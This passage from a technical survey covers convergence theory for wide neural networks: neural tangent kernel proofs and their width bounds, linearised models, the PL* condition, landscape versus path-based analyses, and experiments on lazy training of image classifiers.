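The rest of the proof has to deal with a circular dependence. The errors shrink quickly if K stays close to K^∞, but K stays close to K^∞ only if the weights stay close to their starting values, and that in turn depends on the errors shrinking quickly.

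At initialization, each entry of K is an average over m independent neurons, so it is close to its limit when m is large. A width of order (n²/λ₀²)log(n/δ) is enough to bring K within λ₀/4 of K^∞ with probability at least 1 − δ, and the smallest eigenvalue of K is then at least ¾λ₀.

K changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. A neuron whose weight vector moves by at most R can switch on example i only if |wₖ·xᵢ| was below R at the start. This initial value is a standard Gaussian number, so the probability is at most about 0.8R. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries shows that K moves by less than λ₀/4 if every neuron stays within a distance

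R = cδλ₀/n²

of its start, where c is a small constant. The smallest eigenvalue then remains at least λ₀/2.

As long as it does, the squared error is at most e^(−λ₀t)‖r(0)‖². The speed of each neuron is at most √(n/m) times the size of the error vector, because of the factor 1/√m in the network's formula. Since the error decays exponentially, the total distance a neuron can travel is finite even over unlimited time. It is at most

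2√n‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

If m is large enough, this distance is smaller than R, and it follows that no neuron ever reaches distance R. Suppose one did, and consider the first moment when this happened. Up to that moment the smallest eigenvalue was at least λ₀/2, so the neuron had travelled less than R, which is a contradiction. The smallest eigenvalue therefore never falls below λ₀/2, and the loss goes to zero.

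Width therefore enters the proof twice, by bringing the initial kernel close to its limit and by limiting how far each neuron moves. The movement is the more demanding requirement. The squared initial error is of order n/δ, so the distance travelled is smaller than R when m is at least of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Of the six factors of n, four come from the sum over the kernel's n² entries, one from the neurons' speed and one from the initial error. The required width also grows as 1/λ₀⁴, so near-duplicate inputs require a much wider network. In the example with two inputs, reducing the angle between them from 60° to 1° multiplies the required width by almost 200 million.

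The network can learn even though its neurons hardly move, because their small contributions add up. Each of the m neurons moves by an amount of order 1/√m, and the factor 1/√m in the formula reduces the effect of that movement on the output to order 1/m. Together, the neurons can therefore change the output by an amount that does not shrink with width.

The proof for ordinary gradient descent needs an extra argument because a neuron may switch on or off in the middle of a step. Du and colleagues show that the same width suffices if the learning rate η is of order λ₀/n². After k steps, the squared error is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k times its initial value. Gradient flow on both layers at once also converges, but the required width is larger by a logarithmic factor.

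They also trained networks on 1,000 random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random targets. As the proof predicts, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. But n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 examples, so the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires.

The convergence rate in such theorems depends on the smallest eigenvalue, so it can be slower than the actual rate. In the example with K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], initial errors of (1, 1) shrink like e^(−3t), but the bound guarantees only e^(−t). *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) sets out to replace the standard bound with one that matches observed training curves.

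### Deep networks

In a deep network, K is the sum of one matrix per layer, each built from the gradients with respect to that layer's weights. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so if one of them has a positive smallest eigenvalue, K does too. Showing that K stays stable is harder, because a change in an early layer passes through every later one.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence for smooth activations such as the softplus, log(1 + e^z). The required width grows like n⁴ times a factor exponential in L for fully connected networks with L hidden layers, but only like n⁴L² for residual networks, which have skip connections. Each layer of their residual network adds a correction of relative size 1/L to the signal. A disturbance therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + c/L per layer, for some constant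 c, and by about (1 + c/L)^L over all L layers, which never exceeds e^c.

They presented this as a theoretical explanation of why residual networks are easier to train. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) disagreed in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They proved that for ReLU networks a width polynomial in n, L and 1/φ is enough with or without skip connections, where φ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. Their proof shows that signals and gradients in a randomly initialised ReLU network neither explode nor vanish exponentially with depth. The exponential factor in the earlier result therefore seems to come from its proof technique, and is weak evidence that skip connections make training easier.

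The two groups also make different assumptions about the data. The theorem for smooth activations depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel defined layer by layer, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that nobody had shown this eigenvalue to be reasonably large. They instead assume that no two inputs are too close together, which is easy to check. Their theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, convolutional networks and losses other than the squared error. They concede that their polynomials are too large to apply directly to practical networks, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink.

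Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, gave that width requirement as n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ and reduced it to n⁸L¹²/φ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of outputs. They proved a larger lower bound on the gradient, which implies faster convergence, and a tighter bound on the length of the optimization path. For stochastic gradient descent, their required width still grows as n¹⁷.

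Zou and Gu also show that some bounds can grow faster with n than they appear to. For one hidden layer, λ₀ is at least of order φ/n². If it is of that order, the requirement n⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴.

### The linearised model

If the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion should describe the network well. This expansion, the linearised model, is

f_lin(x) = f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

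The linearized network is linear in the weights but usually not in the input x. The gradients of its output with respect to the weights never change, so its tangent kernel is exactly constant and its squared loss is convex in the weights.

Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, a set of lecture notes, derives the approximation error for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. If b bounds the activation's second derivative and the output weights are +1 or −1, then

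|f(x) − f_lin(x)| ≤ b‖x‖²‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2√m).

When each of the m neurons moves by about 1/√m, the total squared movement ‖θ − θ₀‖² does not grow with m, so the error of the linearised model shrinks like 1/√m. For the ReLU, the corresponding bound shrinks only like m^(−1/6).

In 2019, Jaehoon Lee and his co-workers extended this idea to deep networks in *Wide neural networks of any depth evolve as linear models under gradient descent*. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) give a version for smooth activations and suitable losses, including the squared loss. At every time during training, and for every input in a bounded region, the network and its linearised model differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m, where c depends on the architecture. Ignoring the logarithm, using 100 times as many neurons reduces the bound by a factor of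 ten.

This theorem describes the network's output on new inputs as well as on the training data. Let k(x) be the vector of inner products between the gradient at x and the gradients at the training inputs. For the squared loss, the linearised model at time t predicts

f_t(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))r(0).

On the training inputs, this formula reduces to the exponential decay in the two-example calculation. As t grows, the prediction approaches that of kernel regression, a standard method that doesn't use a network. Sutherland points out that one could then skip training and compute the result from the kernel.

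She also stresses how much depends on the scaling. In the usual parameterisations, the kernel grows with width, though regression with it still makes sense. With some other scalings, the network does not approach its linearised model, however wide it is.

### Cross-entropy and errors that never reach zero

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, and with ordinary labels the kernel can't stay fixed forever. The network outputs a score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. That probability would reach 1 only if the correct class's score were infinitely far above the others, so no finite scores give zero loss.

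For two classes, let z be the correct class's score minus the other's. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)). With a constant kernel κ, z grows at the rate

dz/dt = κ/(1 + e^z).

If z starts at 0, it reaches about 4.6 when κt = 100 and 9.2 when κt = 10,000. Between these times the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, but z keeps growing like the logarithm of time. In the linearised model, changing the output by z requires moving the weights by at least z/√κ, so they eventually leave the region around their starting point where the approximation is accurate. Widening the network enlarges this region and delays the exit, but no finite width prevents it if training continues indefinitely.

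Plenk and colleagues prove that either of two changes keeps the kernel fixed for all training time. The first is a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖², which keeps the weights near their starting values. The second is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the best value of z is log 9, or about 2.2, which the network can reach without moving its weights far. They treat the softmax as part of the loss. If it is instead part of the network, the kernel of the resulting outputs changes during training even at large width.

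Both remedies change the training problem. Training with the penalty minimises a sum of two terms and generally does not reach zero cross-entropy, while with smoothed labels the lowest possible loss is positive. The theorem therefore does not explain how cross-entropy approaches zero when a network is trained on ordinary labels.

But the kernel argument needs to hold only until the network classifies the examples correctly. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches 100 per cent training accuracy in polynomial time. For logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, the required width can even be polylogarithmic (a power of a logarithm). *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits this result to Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, who used a special property of ReLU networks with one hidden layer: multiplying a neuron's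 input weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

### Very deep networks

The infinite-width theorem assumes that depth stays fixed as width grows. If depth grows too, the kernel may not converge. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the ratio of depth to width is large, the kernel varies between random initializations by much more than its mean. The theorem then no longer describes the network, because it relies on a single deterministic kernel, although small ratios are more common in practice.

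St-Arnaud and colleagues study the opposite case, ReLU networks that are much wider than they are deep. As the depth increases, the rescaled kernel approaches an invertible constant matrix. The linearised network can therefore still fit the training data, but its predictions on other inputs no longer depend on the data. They show that the predictions remain useful if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples.

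Depth can also interfere with training. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, explicitly construct weights with zero loss, then examine the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs. Additional layers can cause this matrix to lose rank. When that happens, the tangent kernel has a zero eigenvalue, and gradient descent cannot reduce the error in the corresponding direction. They also note that sufficiently wide networks don't need depth to reach zero loss, since linear regression can already fit generic data.

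Gradient descent can still train some infinitely deep networks, however. *Implicit* networks in effect apply one layer repeatedly until its output settles. *Gradient Descent Optimizes Infinite-Depth ReLU Implicit Networks with Linear Widths* (2022) gives conditions under which gradient descent trains them to a global minimum at an exponential rate, with a width proportional to the number of examples. These networks are quite different from ordinary deep networks because all their layers share the same weights.

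### How wide is wide enough?

Du and colleagues expected that their bound on width, n⁶ for n training examples, could be lowered. Earlier landscape work had shown that in a network with one hidden layer, about n/d neurons, where d is the input dimension, are enough to make every differentiable local minimum global. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) lowered the bound for smooth activations by showing that gradient descent converges once the square root of the number of weights exceeds n, or at a width of about n²/d with one hidden layer. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) proves exponential convergence when gradient descent updates both layers at once, which is more realistic than training the hidden layer alone.

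Proofs for deep networks need far fewer neurons when only one layer has to be wide. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) shows that a single layer of width n suffices when the activation is smooth and the later layers do not get wider. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, extended this approach to the ReLU with a much shorter proof. Since K is a sum over layers, its smallest eigenvalue is at least that of the term from the last layer's weights. That term depends only on the outputs of the last hidden layer, so Nguyen tracks those outputs and does not need to count how many neurons switch on or off.

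This proof works with width n only if the starting weights are specially chosen. With a standard random start, it requires a width of order n² for one hidden layer. For deeper networks with slightly smaller initial output weights than usual, the required width is cubic in n and also grows with the input dimension and the widths of the other layers.

*Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) improved the width bounds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, ordinary gradient descent converges if the width is above both n and (n/d)⁴. The best previous result for such data, with only the first layer trained, required a width of about n⁴/d³.

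The table applies these formulas to the fully connected networks in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. The last column omits constants, logarithms and all factors involving λ₀, φ or depth, so it shows only rough orders of magnitude.

| Theorem | Network | Required width | Neurons for n = 50,000 and d = 2,352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
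| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Du and colleagues, deep | Fully connected, smooth activation | n⁴ × exponential in L | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | One hidden layer, smooth activation | n²/d | 1 × 10⁶ |
| Nguyen, one hidden layer | ReLU | n² | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Nguyen, deep | ReLU, one wide layer, others no wider than the input | n³d³ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
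| Razborov | One hidden layer, ReLU, random inputs | larger of n and (n/d)⁴ | 2 × 10⁵ |

The actual networks had 512 neurons per hidden layer. Even the smallest entry in the table is about 400 times larger, and it assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, whereas many photographs resemble each other. About 21 neurons would already provide as many input weights as there are examples.

In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) give a result closer to practice for deep networks with smooth activations. They argue for comparing the number of examples with the number of weights rather than neurons. For instance, about 24 million weights are enough to fit random labels on 1.2 million ImageNet images. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of K is large at the start of training if the number of weights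 between the last two hidden layers exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. When all layers have similar widths, each layer needs only about √n neurons.

The theorem describes how the required network size grows with the number of examples, but it does not show that a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons is large enough for 50,000 images. Without its logarithmic factor, the requirement would be met, since √n is about 224 and the network has 262,144 weights between its last two hidden layers, more than five per image. But that factor is log⁸(n), which is nearly 200 million for this dataset. The theorem also concerns the kernel at the start of training, and Bombari and colleagues need a specially chosen initialisation to prove that gradient descent then converges.

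Razborov's experiments with synthetic data suggest that much of the remaining gap comes from the proofs. Networks with one hidden layer converged well outside the range in which their kernel stays nearly constant, and he thinks they may converge even with barely enough weights to fit the data. Proving that would take more than a better analysis of the fixed kernel, because the kernel of such networks changes substantially during training.

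## Are the two explanations rivals?

The two explanations are compatible. The convergence proofs for the neural tangent kernel also describe the loss landscape, but only within a ball around the starting weights. The explanations differ on whether the landscape outside that ball matters, and in how much they predict about the course of training.

### The full-rank argument

Take the loss to be F = ½Σᵢrᵢ², where rᵢ is the network's error on example i. Its gradient is

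∇F = Σᵢ rᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ).

If the tangent kernel K has full rank, the n vectors ∇f_θ(xᵢ) are linearly independent, so the sum Σᵢ rᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ) can be zero only if every rᵢ is zero. Every critical point where K has full rank therefore has zero loss. Sun and colleagues include this proof in their survey of landscape results and suggest that one can view it as the foundation of the kernel theory.

Landscape theorists had already used a special case of the condition that the tangent kernel matrix K has full rank. Their theorems on wide networks rely on the matrix Z, whose columns are the last hidden layer's outputs on the n examples. These columns are also the gradients with respect to the output weights, so they contribute ZᵀZ to K. If Z has rank n, K has full rank.

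Bad minima can occur only where K does not have full rank. At the bad minimum of the sigmoid network with inputs −1, 0 and 1, every input weight is zero. The output's gradients with respect to the biases and output weights are therefore the same for all three examples, and its gradients with respect to the input weights are proportional to the input. The errors are 1, −2 and 1. Both their sum and their sum weighted by the inputs are zero, so the three examples' contributions to the loss gradient cancel.

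An arbitrarily small change to these weights restores full rank, but the smallest eigenvalue of K is then tiny and gradient descent still moves very slowly at first. Guaranteeing steady progress requires a lower bound on that eigenvalue.

### From the smallest eigenvalue to convergence

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ throughout some region, with μ positive. The squared length of the gradient is rᵀKr, which is at least μ‖r‖², and ‖r‖² is 2F. Hence

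‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μF.

This is the PL* condition, named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, who each published an inequality of this type in 1963. The star marks a version that compares the loss with zero and needs to hold only in a region. Under gradient flow, PL* implies the exponential decay already derived from the tangent kernel, F(t) ≤ F(0)e^(−2μt).

The condition also limits how far the weights travel. The square root of the loss falls at the rate ‖∇F‖²/(2√F). Since ‖∇F‖ is at least √(2μF), this rate is at least √(μ/2) times ‖∇F‖, which is the speed of the weights. Integrating over time gives

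distance travelled ≤ √(2F(0)/μ) = ‖r(0)‖/√μ.

PL* therefore needs to hold only in a ball of this radius around the starting point, because gradient flow cannot leave the ball before the loss reaches zero. This also proves that the ball contains a global minimum, so its existence doesn't have to be assumed. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, point out that the convergence proofs for wide networks use bounds on distance in this way. Sun and colleagues likewise divide those proofs into a step showing that part of weight space has no bad minima and a step showing that training stays there.

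For example, in the two-weight network with loss ½(vw − 1)², the tangent kernel is v² + w², the squared distance from the origin. At the start (2, 0), the error has size 1. The kernel is at least 1 throughout the ball of radius 1 around this start, so gradient flow can travel at most 1 and never leaves the ball. It actually travels about 0.49. The saddle at the origin lies outside the ball and has no effect on the flow.

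The argument fails when the flow starts at (1, 0). In a ball of radius R < 1 around that point, the kernel can be as small as (1 − R)², so the bound on the distance is 1/(1 − R), which is always larger than R. The flow still converges, because the conserved quantity v² − w² keeps the kernel at 1 or above along the path. A good ball is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

### Not convex, even near a minimum

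Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that PL* should replace convexity in the analysis of over-parameterised networks. The loss is usually not convex around a global minimum, even in a very small ball. Convexity would require the global minima in the ball to form a convex set. But a network with p weights and n targets usually has a curved surface of global minima, of dimension p − n, and the straight line between two of these minima generally leaves the surface, as it does for the hyperbola vw = 1.

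A network with fewer weights than targets usually has isolated minima, and its loss is convex near each of them. Adding weights removes this local convexity but makes the network easier to train, so local convexity cannot be what makes training easy.

Liu and colleagues expect PL* to hold, for some small μ, over most of weight space. They base this on a parameter count. K loses rank only where the n gradients, each with p entries, are linearly dependent. For a typical smooth function, these points form a set of dimension n − 1. In the two-weight network, this set is the origin. The reduced Inception network in the random-label experiments has 1,649,402 weights and must match ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, so n is 500,000 and the set would have dimension 499,999.

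The count is a heuristic that can fail for ReLU networks. When very large biases keep every ReLU active, as in some of the unusual initializations that trapped image classifiers, the network is linear on the training images. The rank of K for each class is then at most the number of values in an image plus one, or a few thousand. With 50,000 images, K is therefore singular throughout an open region of weight space.

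The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove is more limited and assumes smooth activations. It says that PL* holds with high probability in a ball of any chosen radius R around a random Gaussian start, if the width of every hidden layer is at least of order

nR^(6L+2)/(λ₀ − μ)².

Here L is the number of hidden layers, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start, and the formula omits logarithms. The proof bounds the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which shrink like 1/√m as the width m grows, so K cannot change much inside the ball. But a larger ball requires a much wider network. With three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by about a million.

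For gradient descent with a small enough step size, Liu and colleagues need a ball of radius 2ℓ‖r(0)‖/μ, where ℓ is the limit on how fast the outputs can change with the weights. Because of this limit, the weights as a whole must move at least ‖r(0)‖/ℓ to reach any solution.

### What a constant kernel adds

PL* does not require a constant kernel. Suppose we apply a function whose slope varies between 1 and 2 to the output of a wide network. The entries of K can then change by a factor of up to four during training, however wide the network is, but the smallest eigenvalue of K is never below that of the original network's kernel. Liu and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove convergence for wide networks whose kernels change.

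A constant kernel does guarantee a more direct path. Gupta and colleagues compare the path's length with the distance from the start to the nearest global minimum. If ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μF holds everywhere, and κ is the largest curvature of the loss divided by μ, the ratio of length to distance is at most of order √κ, and for some functions it is at least about κ^(1/4). For a convex quadratic loss, such as the squared loss of the linearised model, the ratio is at most of order √(log κ). When κ is 10,000, these three bounds are about 100, 10 and 3, ignoring constants.

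For a wide ReLU network with one output, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the squared gradient near a random start is at least of order φm/n² times the loss, where φ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. This is the PL* condition, which rules out both saddles and bad minima in that region. Their description of the landscape there as "almost convex" is easy to misread, because the condition does not imply convexity.

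A large gradient does not guarantee that a finite step lowers the loss, because the ReLU has a kink. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a second property, which they call semi-smoothness. It limits how far the loss after a step can exceed the value predicted from the gradient. For an ordinary smooth function, this excess is at most proportional to the square of the step length. Semi-smoothness allows an extra term proportional to the step length itself, but this term matters less as the network gets wider.

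They also looked for both properties while training the image classifier VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, plotting the loss around the current weights at six stages from the 5th to the 160th pass through the data. The gradient remained large enough, and moving against it lowered the loss, even though practical training often leaves the ball that the theorem covers. Something like PL* may therefore hold well outside the region where the kernel is nearly constant. The plots show only two directions at each stage, so they are evidence about the path, not the landscape around it.

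PL* cannot hold for every set of targets when a network has fewer weights than targets. For networks that cannot fit their data exactly, Liu and colleagues propose requiring PL* only where the loss is above some level ε. Gradient descent then reduces the loss to ε exponentially fast, regardless of the landscape below that level. They conjecture that many large models trained on equally large datasets behave this way until training stops.

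### Assumptions and predictions

*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) proves that gradient flow converges for deep networks with smooth activations if the width m is of order (n/λ)³, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start of training. It also proves that the kernel changes at a rate of order 1/m. Experiments had suggested this rate, but earlier proofs had guaranteed only 1/√m.

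The first table compares the assumptions of such theorems with those of the theorems that rule out bad basins or bad valleys.

| Assumption | Landscape theorems | Kernel theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Width | At least n neurons in the last hidden layer | Usually a power of n, such as n³ for Huang and Yau |
| Initialisation | None | Random weights with a suitable scale |
| Step size | None, because the theorems do not involve a training method | Small, or infinitely small |
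| Data | Distinct inputs, any targets | Inputs that are not parallel or not too close together, bounded targets |
| Loss | Any loss that is convex in the network's output | Mostly the squared loss; some proofs cover others |

The landscape theorems need weaker assumptions because their conclusions are weaker. To show that training succeeds, one must combine them with an escape theorem, which adds further conditions. The kernel theorems already include the training method, and their conclusions depend on the loss function. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows like log(1/ε) for the squared loss, but their bound for a general convex loss grows like 1/ε. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by 100.

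The second table lists what each programme predicts about training, and whether an experiment can tell them apart.

| Question | Landscape programme | Kernel programme | Can an experiment separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do the weights move? | No prediction | Each neuron moves by about 1/√m | It can test only the kernel programme |
| Does the kernel change? | No prediction | By an amount that shrinks like 1/m | It can test only the kernel programme |
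| Does the starting point matter? | Hardly, if there are no bad minima and all saddles are strict | Yes, the guarantee covers only suitable random starts | Yes, by training one network from different starts |
| What does extra width do? | Removes bad basins once the last hidden layer has n neurons | Brings the network steadily closer to its linearised model | Partly, since both predict that very wide networks train |
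| How fast does the loss fall? | No prediction without an escape theorem | Exponentially, at a rate that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of K | Partly, since PL* with a changing kernel also gives an exponential fall |

A large change in a practical network's kernel during training is evidence against the kernel explanation, but not for the landscape one. Success in very wide networks does not favour either explanation, because both predict it. Changing the starting point is a better test. The image classifiers' failure from unusual starting points contradicts the strongest landscape claim, that training succeeds from almost anywhere, but not the kernel theorems, which do not cover those starting points.

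### The case for studying the whole landscape

Sun and colleagues compare landscape analysis to Claude Shannon's limit on how much information a communication channel can carry. That limit applies to every coding method, including those not yet invented. Similarly, a theorem about the landscape indicates how well any training method could do with enough time, and it still holds when practitioners change the optimiser or the initial weights.

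They suspect that any traps in real landscapes occupy only a small part of weight space, so that a random start usually avoids them. They conjecture that a network with a number of weights proportional to n, trained on generic data from a standard random start with a suitable fixed step size, very probably reaches a loss close to zero. This would cover much smaller networks than the kernel theorems do. Noise might also help, since one can regard stochastic gradient descent as gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss, in which shallow minima may disappear.

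The absence of bad basins makes this conjecture more plausible, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this absence does not prove it. A proof would have to show that few random starts lead to bad regions, and a theorem about whether such regions exist does not show how many starts lead to them.

### The case for following the path

Nadav Cohen argues in *optimization beyond landscape* (2018) that theorists should study the paths that particular optimisers take from particular starting points. He thinks requiring the whole landscape to be well behaved is too strict. He also objects that landscape theorems mostly leave out choices such as initialisation, which strongly affect training in practice.

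His most striking objection concerns linear models. Adding redundant linear layers to such a model can speed up training, even though they make its convex loss non-convex and don't let it represent anything new. This is hard to explain by analyzing only critical points, because by that standard no problem is easier than a convex one with a single critical point.

Cohen and three co-workers applied the path approach to deep linear networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They proved that gradient descent converges exponentially to a global minimum if the initial weights meet two conditions. Neighbouring layers must be approximately balanced, meaning W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} ≈ W_jW_jᵀ, and the initial loss must be lower than that of any solution with less than full rank. If either condition fails, training may not converge to a global minimum.

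A network with three weights and the loss ½(xyz − 1)² shows how the proof works. Balance means that x², y² and z² are equal, and gradient flow keeps them equal. If all three weights start at ½, the initial loss is about 0.38, which is below the loss of ½ at xyz = 0. The loss cannot rise, so the product never falls below 1/8 and no weight falls below ½. The tangent kernel, x²y² + y²z² + x²z², is therefore always at least 3/16, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−3t/8).

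The landscape still has a degenerate saddle at the origin, but this path never approaches it. If all three weights start at −½ instead, the second condition fails and the flow converges to that saddle.

During the successful run, the kernel grows by a factor of 16, from 3/16 to 3, so the network is not in the lazy regime. Proofs about the path can therefore succeed where fixed-kernel theory does not apply. But each proof requires finding a quantity that training preserves or controls, such as the balance between layers. Cohen's result also covers only linear networks.

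## Do practical networks train in the lazy regime?

Most evidence indicates that standard image classifiers do not train lazily from a random start. Their tangent kernels change quickly during the first few passes through the training data, and their linearised models fit the same data far more slowly. The kernel approximation is more accurate later in training, once the kernel has adapted to the data, and when fine-tuning a pretrained network.

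### Laziness without width

In the kernel theorems, a network trains lazily because it is very wide. However, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training comes from the scale of the model's output, so even a model with a single weight can train lazily.

Suppose a model has output α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed positive number, and is trained from w = 1 towards the target 1. The output starts at 0, and training has to raise w² to 1 + 1/α. The linearised model replaces w² − 1 with 2(w − 1), so its weight has to move by 1/(2α). The tangent kernel is the squared derivative of the output with respect to w, 4α²w², which grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training.

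| α | Movement of w | Movement of w in the linearised model | Growth of the kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0488 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.00499 | 0.005 | 1 |

When α is large, the output is so sensitive to w that the model reaches its target before its slope has changed much. Chizat and colleagues turn this into a general criterion by comparing two effects of one small training step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the derivative stays almost the same. For the squared loss, this holds when

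κ = ‖initial error‖ × ‖second derivative‖ / ‖first derivative‖²

is much smaller than 1. In the example, κ is 1/(2α). Multiplying any model's output by α divides κ by α, as long as the initial error stays bounded. The condition is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

A network can have a large output scale without an explicit factor α. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q, where q is the number of weight layers. Large initial weights therefore make such a network lazy if its initial output stays moderate. Initializing neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel can keep it moderate.

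Increasing the width also pushes training toward the lazy regime under the usual scaling. With m random neurons and a factor of 1/√m in front of their sum, κ is at most of order 1/√m. A factor of 1/m instead gives the mean-field scaling, in which the distance neurons move during training does not shrink to zero as m grows.

Whether training is lazy also depends on how long it lasts. Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between a model and its linearised version after K steps by a quantity proportional to K²/α. To keep the same bound for ten times as many steps, α has to be a hundred times larger.

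A lazy model can converge without reaching zero loss. Chizat and colleagues prove that it converges exponentially to a global minimum if it is over-parameterised and α is large enough. If it has too few parameters to match every target near its starting point, it converges to a local minimum that is generally not global.

One teacher–student experiment used three teacher neurons, 50 student neurons and 100 input dimensions, with fresh random examples at each step. The student was large enough to copy the teacher exactly. Stochastic gradient descent did well from small initial weights, but large initial weights, which make training lazy, led to a higher final loss. The kernel explanation relies on there being no bad minima near the initial weights, but in this experiment lazy training apparently stayed near them and ended in one.

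### Linearised image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training could explain the success of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They took VGG-11, a standard image classifier, and subtracted its initial output so that it started at zero. They then multiplied the result by a factor α, which they varied from 1, the ordinary setting, to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped sharply as α increased and then levelled off. After 70 passes through the data, the training loss was still far from zero for every α of 10 or more.

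They also widened the lazy networks, since widening usually improves accuracy. They gave VGG-11 eight times its usual number of channels (the convolutional equivalent of width) and a ResNet seven times its usual number. With α at 10⁷, every ReLU was active on the same test images at the end of training as at the start, a strong sign that the network had stayed close to its linearised model.

| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
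|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The linearised networks failed to fit their training images, even though Chizat and colleagues tuned the learning rate and continued training until test accuracy stabilised. The ordinary networks fitted nearly all of the images, so their success in training cannot come from staying close to these linearised models. A gap in test accuracy alone would not count against the kernel explanation of training, because a fixed kernel might explain why the loss falls while something else explained why the network does well on new images.

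The failure occurred even though the loss of a linearised model is convex in the weights and these models had many more weights than they needed. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to poor conditioning, a large spread between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the kernel. They calculated the kernel of VGG-11 on 500 images, which has 5,000 eigenvalues because there are ten outputs per image. The ten largest (0.2 per cent) were about ten times the size of the next ones, and the rest fell roughly in proportion to 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank.

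This spread slows gradient descent because training becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue is 1/5,000 of the largest, the error along its eigenvector can shrink by at most 0.04 per cent per step, so it takes at least about 2,500 steps to fall by a factor of e. With all 50,000 training images there are a hundred times as many eigenvalues, and the smallest are probably much smaller.

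More computing time would therefore probably have lowered the linearised networks' training loss, but exponential convergence is still slow when the exponent is this small. The ordinary networks fitted the images within a normal training run, so either the fit did not depend on the slow directions of their initial kernels or the kernels changed during training.

Random-pixel images gave a similar spread of eigenvalues, which suggests that the poor conditioning comes from the network rather than from the photographs. Other architectures might be better conditioned, and some optimisers work better on badly conditioned problems. Chizat and colleagues did not rule out either possibility, so their experiment does not show that every fixed kernel would train slowly on CIFAR-10.

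### The accuracy of fixed kernels

One can avoid slow gradient descent by solving kernel regression directly. According to Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computation needed for the exact solution grows with the cube of the number of training examples. This solution fits the training set perfectly whenever the kernel matrix is invertible, so only accuracy on new data can distinguish such a kernel from a trained network.

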